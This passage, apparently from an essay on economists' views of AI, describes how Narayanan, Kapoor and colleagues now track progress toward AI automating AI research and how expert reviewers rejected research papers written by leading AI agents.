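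More economists belong in the quadrant than the title suggests, including Moll, Imas and Jones. But neither of the chart's axes measures fear of takeover. Two people who agree about AI's potential and about bottlenecks could still disagree about whether anyone can control a superhuman system.

The normal-technology camp has changed most in its attitude to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they rarely discussed it because they didn't expect it to produce superintelligence, and they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. In November 2026, measuring progress towards it was the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they want early warning in case they are wrong.

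They think AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check and much less at open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This is good evidence that those agents couldn't replace a research team, but weaker evidence about progress inside AI companies, where many results are easy to check. A training method that makes a model learn faster is valuable even if the AI that found it can't write a publishable paper.

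Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The results will matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's views on both growth and control, because the two acknowledged in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.
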